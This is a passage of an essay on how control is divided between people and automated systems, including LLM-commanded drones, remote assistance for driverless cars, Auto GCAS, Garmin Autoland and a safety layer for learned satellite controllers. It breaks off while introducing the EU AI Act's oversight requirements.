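Real drones are harder to command than simulated ones. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) describes a test in which one model directed two small drones to find three numbered signs, add up the numbers and fly to the chair with that total. One drone read 5, the other read 20 and 35, and the model sent the first drone to chair 60. In simpler tests with a single drone, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 45% of flights, compared with 64% in simulation, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 30%, compared with 46%. The drones' hardware caused part of the difficulty and mattered as much as the choice of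 model.

An operator who gives orders in plain language can direct the vehicles very flexibly. But she may not know how the language model has interpreted her words, so it matters whether she can inspect the plan before it runs. In *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (2026), the system displays the model's code and sends it to the simulated drone only after the user confirms. This corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

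How much protection that offers depends on whether the user can tell what the code will do. Suppose she asks the drones to survey a perimeter but stay away from a school, and the model's code omits the restriction. She would have to notice that something is missing from a list of coordinates, whereas on a map she would see the route pass over the school. IHMC's operators had this kind of preview, since they could see the robot's arm in its new position before it moved. TypeFly's short programs might also be easier to check than ordinary code, although its developers restricted the language for speed.

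Checking that commands are valid doesn't catch every error. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), some missions failed even though the model produced valid commands and the drone correctly detected the object. The distances in the commands were slightly wrong, so the drone stopped short of the target or flew past it. A person approving a command such as "move forward 3 metres" would have had no obvious reason to object.

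Users' opinions of these systems don't show whether the users would catch such mistakes. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with drone or robot experience compared recordings of different systems carrying out tasks. They generally preferred the new system to one that used a single model without external tools, but their preference was weaker for complex tasks, where the new system was slow. They didn't give any orders or approve any plans.

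UAV-SwarmAgent's developers plan to compare giving instructions in plain language with setting every point on the route by hand, measuring planning time, workload and how well people detect errors. Plain language should be quicker, but operators may miss more errors, because in Layton and colleagues' first case, airline pilots who received finished routes checked them less closely than those who drew their own.

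## Driverless cars and their remote assistants

A driverless car usually starts the exchange with its remote assistant, whereas an operator who gives drones an order in plain language starts it herself. The car's software does the driving, and when it can't interpret a scene, it sends a question to an assistant in an office that may be thousands of miles away. The assistant knows nothing about the car's situation until the question arrives, and the software can often reject what she proposes.

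### A robot that asks for help

The roboticist Terrence Fong worked out this arrangement around 2000 for remotely operated vehicles. In the usual design, a person gives commands and the robot carries them out. Fong's *Collaborative Control* (2001) let the robot start a dialogue instead. It could ask a person whether an obstacle was passable, and if no answer came, it decided for itself.

In an earlier paper with the same title, Fong (1999) described the human as an "imprecise, limited source of information", which the robot should treat like any other noisy part of the system. He thought this would suit jobs such as operating several vehicles or a planetary rover, which go poorly when a person is always in charge. In *Robot as Partner*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur wrote that the person's answers make up for gaps in the robot's autonomy. Fong (2002) also wanted robots to have more freedom than tools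 that wait for commands or carry them out blindly.

Fong's robot uses people to gather data, like the computer consultant that Woods imagined. But a person who only tells a robot that the thing ahead is tall grass has a smaller job than Woods's user, as long as nobody later blames her for where the robot went.

### What Waymo's assistants see and do

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, runs a similar commercial service. In February 2026 it had about 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is roughly one assistant for every 43 cars. About half of the assistants worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Each assistant waits in a pool for the next request, usually deals with it in seconds, and then returns to the pool, rather than watching particular cars.

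In a typical request, described in Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car reaches a building site with an unusual arrangement of traffic cones, and its software asks an assistant to confirm which lane they are meant to close. Simpler requests include checking whether a car is clean or empty. Waymo's 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey adds that the software may send a request as an extra precaution even when it could confidently proceed.

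The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected around the car. She can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. She then answers the car's question or, in harder cases, marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane or proposes a path.

The software checks a proposed path against its own sensor data and can reject or delay it. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that route. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, then rejoined the road after the assistant proposed it. If a car can't continue even with an assistant's help, Waymo may send someone to collect it.

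Waymo's most experienced assistants, all in the United States, deal with collisions and the police. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. An assistant in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. Waymo has also built a tool that lets these assistants prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, they had used it only in training.

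Waymo insists that remote assistance is not driving. At a Senate hearing that month, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, described an assistant's guidance as "just one additional input", The Blaze reported. The safety researcher Philip Koopman replied in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that one additional input can be enough to make somebody a driver. He suggested that while a car waits for help, it might count as having a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise.

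Peña is right that a remote assistant doesn't steer or brake. But how much the assistant's answer determines what the car does matters more to a passenger or a pedestrian than whether the assistant is driving.

### From steering the car to answering a question

Engineers can give a remote person more or less authority than Waymo does. The table lists five designs, from most authority to least, with the closest examples from the letters seven companies sent to Markey in early 2026.

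| Design | What the person determines | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct remote driving | Steering, braking and speed | Tesla's staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Drawing a trajectory | The exact path | Waymo's staff can propose a path in the most complex cases |
| Setting waypoints | Points to pass through, while the software plans the driving between them | Tesla's staff can change a car's destination or waypoints |
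| Choosing among proposed paths | Which of the software's plans to use | Motional's and May Mobility's staff can approve a plan |
| Correcting what the car perceives | What an object is, or whether a lane is open | Waymo's staff confirm which lane the cones close |

The examples don't fit perfectly, because the software can usually reject what the person proposes. Someone who draws a path that a car must follow has more authority than a Waymo assistant who draws the same path as a suggestion. No level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes a machine that can reject a person's proposed solution.

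Motional describes the fourth design most fully. When a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends the assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. At May Mobility, assistants can approve choices that could take a car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, but the software must still validate the manoeuvre before carrying it out.

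*User Interface for Recommending Remote Assistance Actions*, a Waymo patent application by Winter and Nihalani, describes a screen that overlays one or more proposed trajectories on a view of the road ahead. This would let the remote assistant see where on the road each option would take the car. The application alone doesn't show that Waymo uses the design.

Network delay is a strong reason to prefer the designs lower in the table. A remote driver sees where the car was when the camera recorded the image, and her command takes time to travel back. The next table shows how far the car moves during those two delays combined, excluding her reaction time. Waymo's median delay of 250 milliseconds each way to its overseas staff implies a round trip of half a second.

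| Speed | Distance in 0.3 seconds | Distance in 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 6.7 m |
| 65 mph | 8.7 m | 14.5 m |

At 65 mph, the car would travel about three times its own length before a command based on the latest image could arrive. The remote driver would face the same lag with every correction, so she could easily steer too far and then too far back. Tesla reduces this problem by letting its staff start driving only when the car is stationary and its software has granted them access.

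When a remote assistant sends a trajectory or waypoints, the car's software steers and brakes using current data, so a delay matters only if the scene changes before the car reaches that part of the path. An approval takes a single message, and the software can recheck the plan before using it. The answer to a question about traffic cones may stay correct for hours.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' letters, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The office still criticises the companies because their average one-way delays range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. This is one of its weaker complaints, since an extra tenth of a second on the network changes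 little when Waymo's assistants take seconds to read and answer a request.

Its complaint about secrecy is stronger. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Waymo argues that the number of requests isn't "material to understanding the performance" of its software, because the software resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. Waymo may be right about how well the cars drive, but the number of requests also determines how many assistants it needs.

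Trends within one company can mislead for a related reason. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, after its cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Motional didn't publish the total number of interactions, so these figures show that the mix changed but not how much less help the cars need.

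### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote assistant can determine what a driverless car does just by answering a factual question. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an assistant in Michigan, who answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

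These findings, from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), are preliminary. Nobody crashed, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. But the Waymo had been the first to stop. It would have obeyed the law if it had stayed stopped until the bus left, so the remote assistant made the outcome worse.

Markey's office takes this as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, more because the software can check some kinds of advice better than others than because the companies are dishonest. The software can test a proposed path against its sensor data, as it did when the cyclist appeared. But it presumably sent the question about the bus because its sensor data hadn't settled it, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Asking would also serve no purpose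 if the software kept its own estimate whenever the assistant disagreed.

So a one-word answer, at the bottom of the table of designs, may control the car more completely than a path near the top. As one remedy, the software could act on a "yes" at once but require a second assistant to confirm a "no", since waiting needlessly behind a bus is much less harmful than passing children who are about to cross.

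The assistant may have misread the picture, but the NTSB hasn't determined the cause. The Senate office also asks whether she had a US driving licence and whether she saw an outdated image, but neither issue seems a likely explanation. Waymo's assistants without US licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The stop arms were still out after her answer arrived, so a typical delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly have mattered.

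Her mistake can't explain the wider problem either. Austin's school district reported several such incidents, and Waymo had already recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In November 2026 federal regulators began investigating whether the update had failed.

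### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They can do this alone, but in some cases the software requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe and appropriate to go. It then waits for the answer, which normally comes quickly.

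For the first few hours, this worked without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and the assistants fell behind. Some cars stayed at dark intersections waiting for confirmation, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its taxi service and worked faster to park the cars or call them back to the depot. It resumed most of the service the next day.

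An invented example shows how assistants can fall behind so fast. Suppose 800 cars each meet a dark signal after every two minutes of driving, and an assistant needs 20 seconds to answer a request. If all 70 assistants do nothing else, they can answer 210 requests a minute, but the cars would send about 340 a minute if no car had to wait for an assistant. A queue therefore forms and grows until each car spends nearly two minutes at every signal.

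If the cars requested help at only one signal in four, they would send fewer than 100 requests a minute, and there would be almost no queue. A modest change in how often cars need help can therefore determine whether they pause briefly or block a junction. The real assistants were also serving Waymo's other cities, so fewer would have been free.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area during those eleven hours. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to collect it after the rest. Emergency workers moved two cars themselves. The total overstates the effect of the dark signals, because it includes stops for ordinary traffic, other people's erratic driving and congestion from the power cut. Waymo didn't publish how many cars were waiting for an assistant.

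Waymo describes its assistants' role as advice, but at those intersections a missing answer had the same effect as a veto. The assistants had the authority to let each car go but not enough time to use it. Fong's robot avoided this problem by deciding for itself when no answer came, as level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale also allows. That default would have kept traffic moving, at the risk of sending a car through an intersection that its software had misread.

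Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, has a third default, which is that a lorry should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds to its request. This is sensible for one lorry with a bad connection, but it works less well when hundreds of cars lose remote help at once, because a city street may not have room for them all to pull over.

Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, so that they can respond sooner. Staff can also now mark a whole region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The second change is more useful because it replaces hundreds of identical answers with a single decision, but a mistake in that decision could affect every car in the region.

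Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and can bring in more of them, transfer work between centres or reduce the number of taxis available. Reducing the number of taxis limits the demands on assistants before they are overloaded, but a sudden power cut could still happen when most of the cars are already on the road.

### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back the vehicles behind them. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country.

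*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall that followed covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The company reported no collisions or injuries. Since it had no permanent fix, it kept the cars off freeways.

It isn't clear whether remote staff played any part, and the answer would affect the remedy. The DMV's spokesperson blamed repeated incursions into construction zones, and Waymo's statement on the recall, as Claims Journal reports it, refers to how its automated driving system handles closed lanes. Neither explanation mentions a remote assistant, but one may still have been involved.

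If the cars sent requests and assistants answered wrongly, Waymo needs better displays, better training or a second check, as with the school bus. Better assistants wouldn't help if the cars sent no requests. Waymo's own example of a scene where its software requests help is a building site with unusual cones, so the company knew that such scenes were difficult. But software that misreads a closure with high confidence wouldn't send a request, and Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars for mistakes.

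An assistant can therefore see the road only if the software detects that it might be wrong. Continuous monitoring would remove that condition, but one assistant for every 43 cars is too few to do it properly. Waymo could instead have other software look for signs of trouble, such as a car in a lane that the highway authority has listed as closed, and alert an assistant even when the driving software detects no problem. On a freeway, the assistant would have limited time to intervene, so the car would probably have to slow down or leave the road before getting an answer.

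### Rules for remote staff

Existing rules differ considerably in how they treat remote staff. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to Senator Markey's office. Markey wrote to the companies on 3 February 2026, and by the end of March he was calling for federal oversight, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. Federal regulators can still set conditions in particular cases. For example, Zoox operates under an exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and requires training and reporting.

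California has more detailed rules. Zoox cites section 227.38(f) of the DMV's regulations as the source of its training requirements for remote staff. Nuro, which develops driverless technology, says the DMV reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to the necessary permits. The Public Utilities Commission requires companies to report data on "stoppage events," which it defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help.

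A state law adopted in 2024, Assembly Bill 1777, also requires a two-way voice link from July 2026, so that emergency workers beside a driverless car can talk to a remote operator. A shooting in Austin, described in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), shows why such a link is needed. A police officer who had to move a Waymo car could see what had to happen better than anyone in an office, but he couldn't make the car do it straight away. He needed about 30 seconds to get into it and almost another minute, in contact with Waymo, to disengage the software and drive the car into a garage.

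The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the main duty on a company, the licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during any journey where nobody on board is in a position to take control. This duty goes further than answering requests, so an operator whose cars drove into closed lanes without asking for help couldn't defend itself by pointing out that its assistants had answered every question. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to regulations, and the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

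Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each car to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely deactivate it and approve manoeuvres. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, its software must propose possible manoeuvres and give the supervisor enough data to judge them. If a manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must refuse it and bring itself to a safe state. A separate ordinance, which took effect in December 2025, covers remote driving.

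The German law therefore requires both observability and directability, with the supervisor choosing among proposed paths. The car also cannot legally continue without the supervisor's approval, which protects other road users when one car is stuck behind a badly parked van. But if a storm blocked a hundred streets at once, each car that needed to cross a solid line would have to wait its turn for a supervisor.

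## Aircraft and spacecraft systems that act without asking

A driverless car in Germany can stop until its technical supervisor approves a manoeuvre, but a fighter diving towards a hillside has no time to wait. In the MITRE guide, McDermott and colleagues give designers conflicting advice about who should decide. They recommend limiting automation so that it "always retains a subordinate position to the operator", but also ask designers to consider giving it final authority over some time-critical decisions.

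The first recommendation comes from Billings's work on aviation automation, and the second from a 2004 review of trust in automation by John Lee and Katrina See. A designer can partly follow both, because a machine that acts without asking can still let a person set its limits beforehand, stop it or take back control. How useful those powers are depends on whether the person has the time and information to use them.

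### A fighter that pulls up by itself

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, fixated on a target or unconscious from a hard turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them.

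The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It takes over and flies the recovery only when the path would barely clear the ground.

A hypothetical example shows why the system doesn't ask the pilot first. Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres a second, and pulls up along a circular arc with a net acceleration of four times gravity. The arc's radius, r, is v²/a, or about 1,590 metres, so the aircraft loses r(1 − cos 30°), or about 210 metres, before it levels off. If the pilot needs two seconds to notice a warning and react, the aircraft falls another 250 metres first. A system that acts alone can therefore wait until the aircraft is about 210 metres above the ground, but a warning has to come at about 460 metres.

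That difference matters in a strafing run, when the pilot dives at the ground on purpose. An alarm at 460 metres would often go off when nothing was wrong. Air Combat Command lists among the system's design requirements that it should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. By acting late, the system protects the pilot's life and leaves her with authority over the aircraft for as long as she could still recover.

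The pilot can also see the intervention coming. McDermott and colleagues describe two chevrons on her head-up display that move closer together as the intervention approaches. When their tips touch, the aircraft starts to pull up. She can see from the gap how long she has left to pull up herself and make the intervention unnecessary.

The pilot also has an override, according to Defence Blog. Seeing that the map was wrong would be useful, but a pilot who first notices the danger when the chevrons touch has no time to work out whether she or the map is right. For a pilot who is watching, the arrangement resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless the person stops it, but an unconscious pilot can't stop it.

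### Twelve saves and what they leave out

The US Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. Within four months it had saved two pilots, pulling the first out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In a later case, an allied trainee lost consciousness in a turn and could not have responded to a warning or a request for approval. The system took over and rolled his aircraft upright, according to the magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, and he survived.

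Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the totals at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither source dates its figures, so the current totals may be higher. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying into terrain. The technology moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will install it on two more aircraft types.

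The saves are good evidence that the system works, because the pilots were about to hit the ground and hadn't recovered by themselves. But a count of saves doesn't include unneeded pull-ups or times pilots used the override, so it doesn't measure how much authority pilots lose to the system.

### An aircraft that chooses its own airport

Garmin Autoland takes over for much longer. It is for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly, and anyone on board can activate it by pressing a button. It can also activate itself, but it first gives people plenty of time to object.

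On a King Air, a twin-engined business aircraft, a message appears if nobody has touched a Garmin control for 20 minutes. If nobody responds, the message turns amber after another minute and red 30 seconds later, and the landing sequence begins (King Air Magazine, 2023). Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (2024) says the system starts to fly the aircraft up to 10 seconds after somebody presses the activation button, or two minutes after an automatic activation. A pilot can cancel at any time by pressing the autopilot button or the red disconnect button once.

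Autoland looks for airports within about 200 nautical miles and, unlike NASA's airport recommender, picks one itself. According to Garmin, it chooses based on factors such as distance, runway length and fuel, then steers around terrain and bad weather. It lowers the landing gear, brakes on the runway and shuts down the engines. The Engadget article *Garmin's new nav system can emergency land small planes* (2019) reported that the people on board see a map and get plain-language updates.

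This design makes sense for passengers who can't fly, since they would have little basis for choosing between airports, but two conscious pilots were aboard the first time it was used in an emergency.

### The first emergency use of Autoland

On 20 December 2025, a King Air with only its two pilots on board was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The aircraft's emergency systems engaged, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the plane there safely. *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (Thurber) quotes a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation.

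According to that statement, the pilots decided to leave the system engaged while they monitored it and stood ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud and ice above mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. The operator also mentions the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems.

So the pilots could either accept Autoland's whole plan or fly the aircraft themselves. Of the five powers described earlier, they had the weakest, stopping the machine, and the strongest, taking over, but none of the three in between. They couldn't have named another airport and let Autoland fly them there. The circuit designer in Woods's example had the same difficulty, but the pilots had much less time to redo the work by hand.

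They couldn't easily correct the system's radio messages, either. It announced "pilot incapacitation" and predicted a landing in 19 minutes. Another crew heard a couple of calls from somebody who seemed to be speaking through an oxygen mask, then nothing. The tower treated the aircraft as having no working radio and cleared it to land on any runway. The operator later said that reports of incapacitation were wrong and came solely from the automated messages. The broadcasts did clear the way for the aircraft, but controllers would also have benefited from knowing its pilots were awake. A button marked "pilots conscious" would have let the crew tell them without giving up the automatic landing.

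Accounts differ on how Autoland started. Daleo's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* quotes Buffalo River Aviation's chief executive as saying that it activated by itself when the cabin pressure became unsafe. But the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, which covers three other types of aircraft, explains that after an emergency descent, Autoland first checks whether the pilot responds. If the King Air works the same way, the descent probably began automatically and the pilots then let the check expire without responding. That would fit AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, which reports that they deliberately let the system keep control.

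The operator is the main source for this account, and it has an interest in presenting its pilots' choice as deliberate. Garmin's first statement confirmed only that Autoland activated and the aircraft landed successfully, not what the screens showed the crew. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that the FAA had opened an investigation.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but it had only one recorded use in an emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One safe landing shows the system can work, but gives little idea of how often it would choose a poor airport.

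### A learned controller and its safety layer

Auto GCAS and Autoland follow procedures that engineers designed. The US Air Force's Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space programme (STARS) instead trained neural networks to steer satellites. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical mission in which one or more small satellites fly around another to inspect it.

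The networks learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Each network fired thrusters or turned the simulated satellite, and received a numerical reward when this helped the inspection. The training software adjusted the network to increase its reward, and repeated the process many times.

A separate safety layer checks each of the network's commands before the satellite carries it out. The programme developed this layer to enforce 14 limits at once, such as keeping a safe distance, maintaining battery charge and not pointing sensitive instruments at the Sun. Safe commands pass through unchanged, and the main version of the layer replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. For limits that don't fit this method, such as total fuel use, the layer can switch to a backup controller.

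A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose the satellite must stay at least 20 metres from its target, and d is its distance in metres. Its safety margin is h = d − 20, and the layer limits its approach speed to 0.01h metres a second. At 100 metres, it can approach at up to 0.8 metres a second, so the layer allows a command for 0.5. At 40 metres, the limit is 0.2, and the layer reduces the same command to that speed. At 20 metres, the limit is zero. (The real layer works with thrust, which is more complicated.)

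An operator can easily direct this layer. If she changes the minimum distance to 50 metres, she can calculate that the speed limit at 100 metres will fall from 0.8 to 0.5. She can do much less with the neural network:

| What the operator wants to do | Safety layer | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Change a number | Set a new value for a limit | No equivalent |
| Change priorities | Rank the limits by importance | Select a network trained with different priorities |
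| Remove part of its behaviour | Turn off a limit | No equivalent |
| Replace it entirely | No equivalent described | Send scripted commands |

A trained network has no setting for fuel economy. Engineers expressed the importance of fuel in the reward, which shaped all the network's internal values together during training but isn't part of the controller that flies the satellite. To change the balance between fuel and speed, engineers normally have to change the reward and retrain the network. A network may also fail in conditions unlike those it trained in.

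To get around this, the programme explored training a network on many different weightings so that the operator could choose one during the mission. In a separate study, the network's behaviour followed the chosen weighting, and it used much less fuel than ordinary trained networks while still inspecting well. But Hobbs and colleagues decided the method wasn't mature enough for the operator's interface.

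The interface displays several possible trajectories, each from a different algorithm. The operator can explore them and pick one or substitute her own plan, but after that she has few ways to direct particular actions. She could use the safety limits to keep the satellite away from a damaged antenna, but not to make it inspect that antenna first.

Hobbs and colleagues tested the control software in simulation, on small drones that imitated satellites, and on spacecraft processors. They left testing the interface with operators to future work, so there is no evidence yet that people can use all these controls well. For example, an operator who turns off one limit to save time might not foresee how the network will behave without it.

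The safety layer can also override a person's commands. In a related laboratory test, the unverified controller was a person with a joystick, and the software kept a simulated sensor from pointing into a forbidden region whatever the person did. Connecting the layer this way gives the machine final authority over each movement but leaves people with authority over the limits.

### A simulated patrol with an autonomous pilot

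In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at Georgia Tech used a similar kind of safety filter in a simulator study. The 28 participants, aged 19 to 35 and mostly from the university and the surrounding area, acted as intelligence analysts on a patrol aircraft flown by an autonomous pilot. They had to identify enemy ships among fishing and cargo ships. The aircraft had to get close enough to classify each ship, but enemy ships would damage it if it came within range of their weapons.

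The researchers compared two versions of the autonomous pilot. The Waypoint version followed a fixed search pattern, and the analyst had to send it around enemy ships by setting new waypoints. The Collision Avoidance version steered around them by itself. Each participant used both versions with a few ships and with many.

With few ships, there was almost no damage in either version. With many, Collision Avoidance greatly reduced damage, but missions took longer. Its results were also more consistent. On a 0-to-1 scale that weighted damage and time equally, the middle half of its scores spanned 0.057, compared with 0.163 for Waypoint.

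That range leaves out the worst results, which matter most here. When enemy ships crowded together, the filter sometimes couldn't find a safe path. It gave no warning, and the aircraft kept flying towards the danger. Participants could have set a new course, but some didn't notice in time. At least five of the high damage scores came from such failures. The experiment's design implies that about 27 people each flew this condition once, so the failures would have affected nearly a fifth of the flights.

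Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest over-reliance as an explanation, which seems reasonable. They also found that when there were many ships, 70.3% of participants correctly answered a question about the situation after using Waypoint, but only 44.4% did after using Collision Avoidance. The questions were different, which weakens the comparison. In the researchers' examples, Waypoint users had to recall how many red targets appeared, while Collision Avoidance users had to name the emptiest quarter of the search area. Eye tracking showed no significant difference in how long people looked at the display.

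A warning would have been a better remedy for the silent failures than asking people to be more vigilant. Software that searches for a safe command can normally detect when none exists, and the aircraft could have sounded an alarm at that moment. The participants had enough authority to save the aircraft, but they didn't know they needed to use it.

### Keeping authority while getting help

Slides that appear to describe the same experiment report on 27 participants and two further versions of the autonomous pilot. In Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues' *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, the four versions divide authority and responsibility differently:

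| Version | Authority over the route | Responsibility for avoiding enemy ships | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Person | Person | Neutral |
| Search Optimization | Person, who can ask for suggestions | Person | Neutral |
| Collision Avoidance | Person | Shared | Clear favourite |
| Collaborative | Shared, and the machine can refuse a waypoint | Person | Negative |

Participants liked Collision Avoidance because it helped them avoid enemy ships while they kept full authority over navigation. They disliked that the Collaborative version refused without explaining why. The researchers concluded that people wanted to keep authority but share responsibility for the aircraft's safety.

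The Collaborative version had more than one fault, so its unpopularity doesn't prove that people object to every machine that can refuse them. It left the person solely responsible for avoiding the ships but could reject the waypoint she had chosen to avoid them. It also gave no reason for rejecting a waypoint, so she couldn't tell whether the refusal was sensible. People might have disliked it less if it had explained its refusals.

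Participants preferred Collision Avoidance even though it combined their waypoints with its own avoidance manoeuvres and so could alter their route near an enemy ship. They apparently didn't see this as a loss of authority, perhaps because the aircraft was still going where they wanted. But most were young people without a pilot's training or legal responsibility for an aircraft, and experienced captains might feel differently.

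### When the machine should have the last word

The case for giving a machine final authority is strongest when a person can't exercise that authority. An unconscious pilot can't approve a recovery, and a disoriented one may refuse it because she believes she is flying level. Even an alert pilot may not have the two seconds she needs to respond. Requiring the pilot's approval in these conditions would leave her with only nominal authority and would often kill her.

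However, a machine acts on a limited description of the world. A terrain map may be wrong, and the Georgia Tech filter could fail when several ships surrounded the aircraft. The MITRE guide adopts Billings's view that operators must be able to exceed normal limits when safety requires it. A pilot might need to fly very low through a valley to escape a missile, and a system that forced her to climb could get her shot down.

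Automation may also weaken pilots' skills, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee warned in November 2026 that over-reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal flights into terrain (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). Auto GCAS prevents this same type of accident, but the warning applies more to leaving routine flying to an autopilot than to a system that intervenes for a few seconds in an emergency. A fighter pilot with Auto GCAS still flies the rest of the mission herself, though she might take more risks if she trusts the system to rescue her.

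Much of this disagreement depends on how urgent the decision is and how harmful a mistake would be. For Auto GCAS, waiting is likely to be fatal, while an unnecessary pull-up usually only interrupts an attack, so it makes sense for the system to act first and let the pilot override it. Autoland's choice of airport is much less urgent, since the King Air's crew had 19 minutes after one of its announcements. A conscious crew should be able to change the airport, and Autoland should choose alone only if nobody responds.

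When a pilot overrides an automated system, the system can't easily distinguish disagreement from confusion. Garmin's systems treat some resistance as a sign of confusion. AOPA's *Hands Off* explains that they gently push the controls back if the aircraft banks too steeply or flies too fast or too slowly. If the pilot keeps resisting, the autopilot levels the aircraft. Unless the pilot presses a button to turn the autopilot off, Autoland eventually begins.

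That is a better test than how hard she pulls on the controls, because a disoriented pilot may pull hard by instinct but is less likely to press a particular button by accident. If she does press it by accident, a message on the display explains how to turn Autoland back on.

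## European rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require that people overseeing AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, be able to understand, ignore and stop them. But the Act doesn't entitle these overseers to see a system's other options or to shape its solution.

Aircraft come under separate rules. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for more than the Act requires, though mainly for systems that share the pilot's authority.

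### Five things an overseer must be able to do

The current law, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, puts the main duty on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must supply it in a form that lets the overseers do five things:

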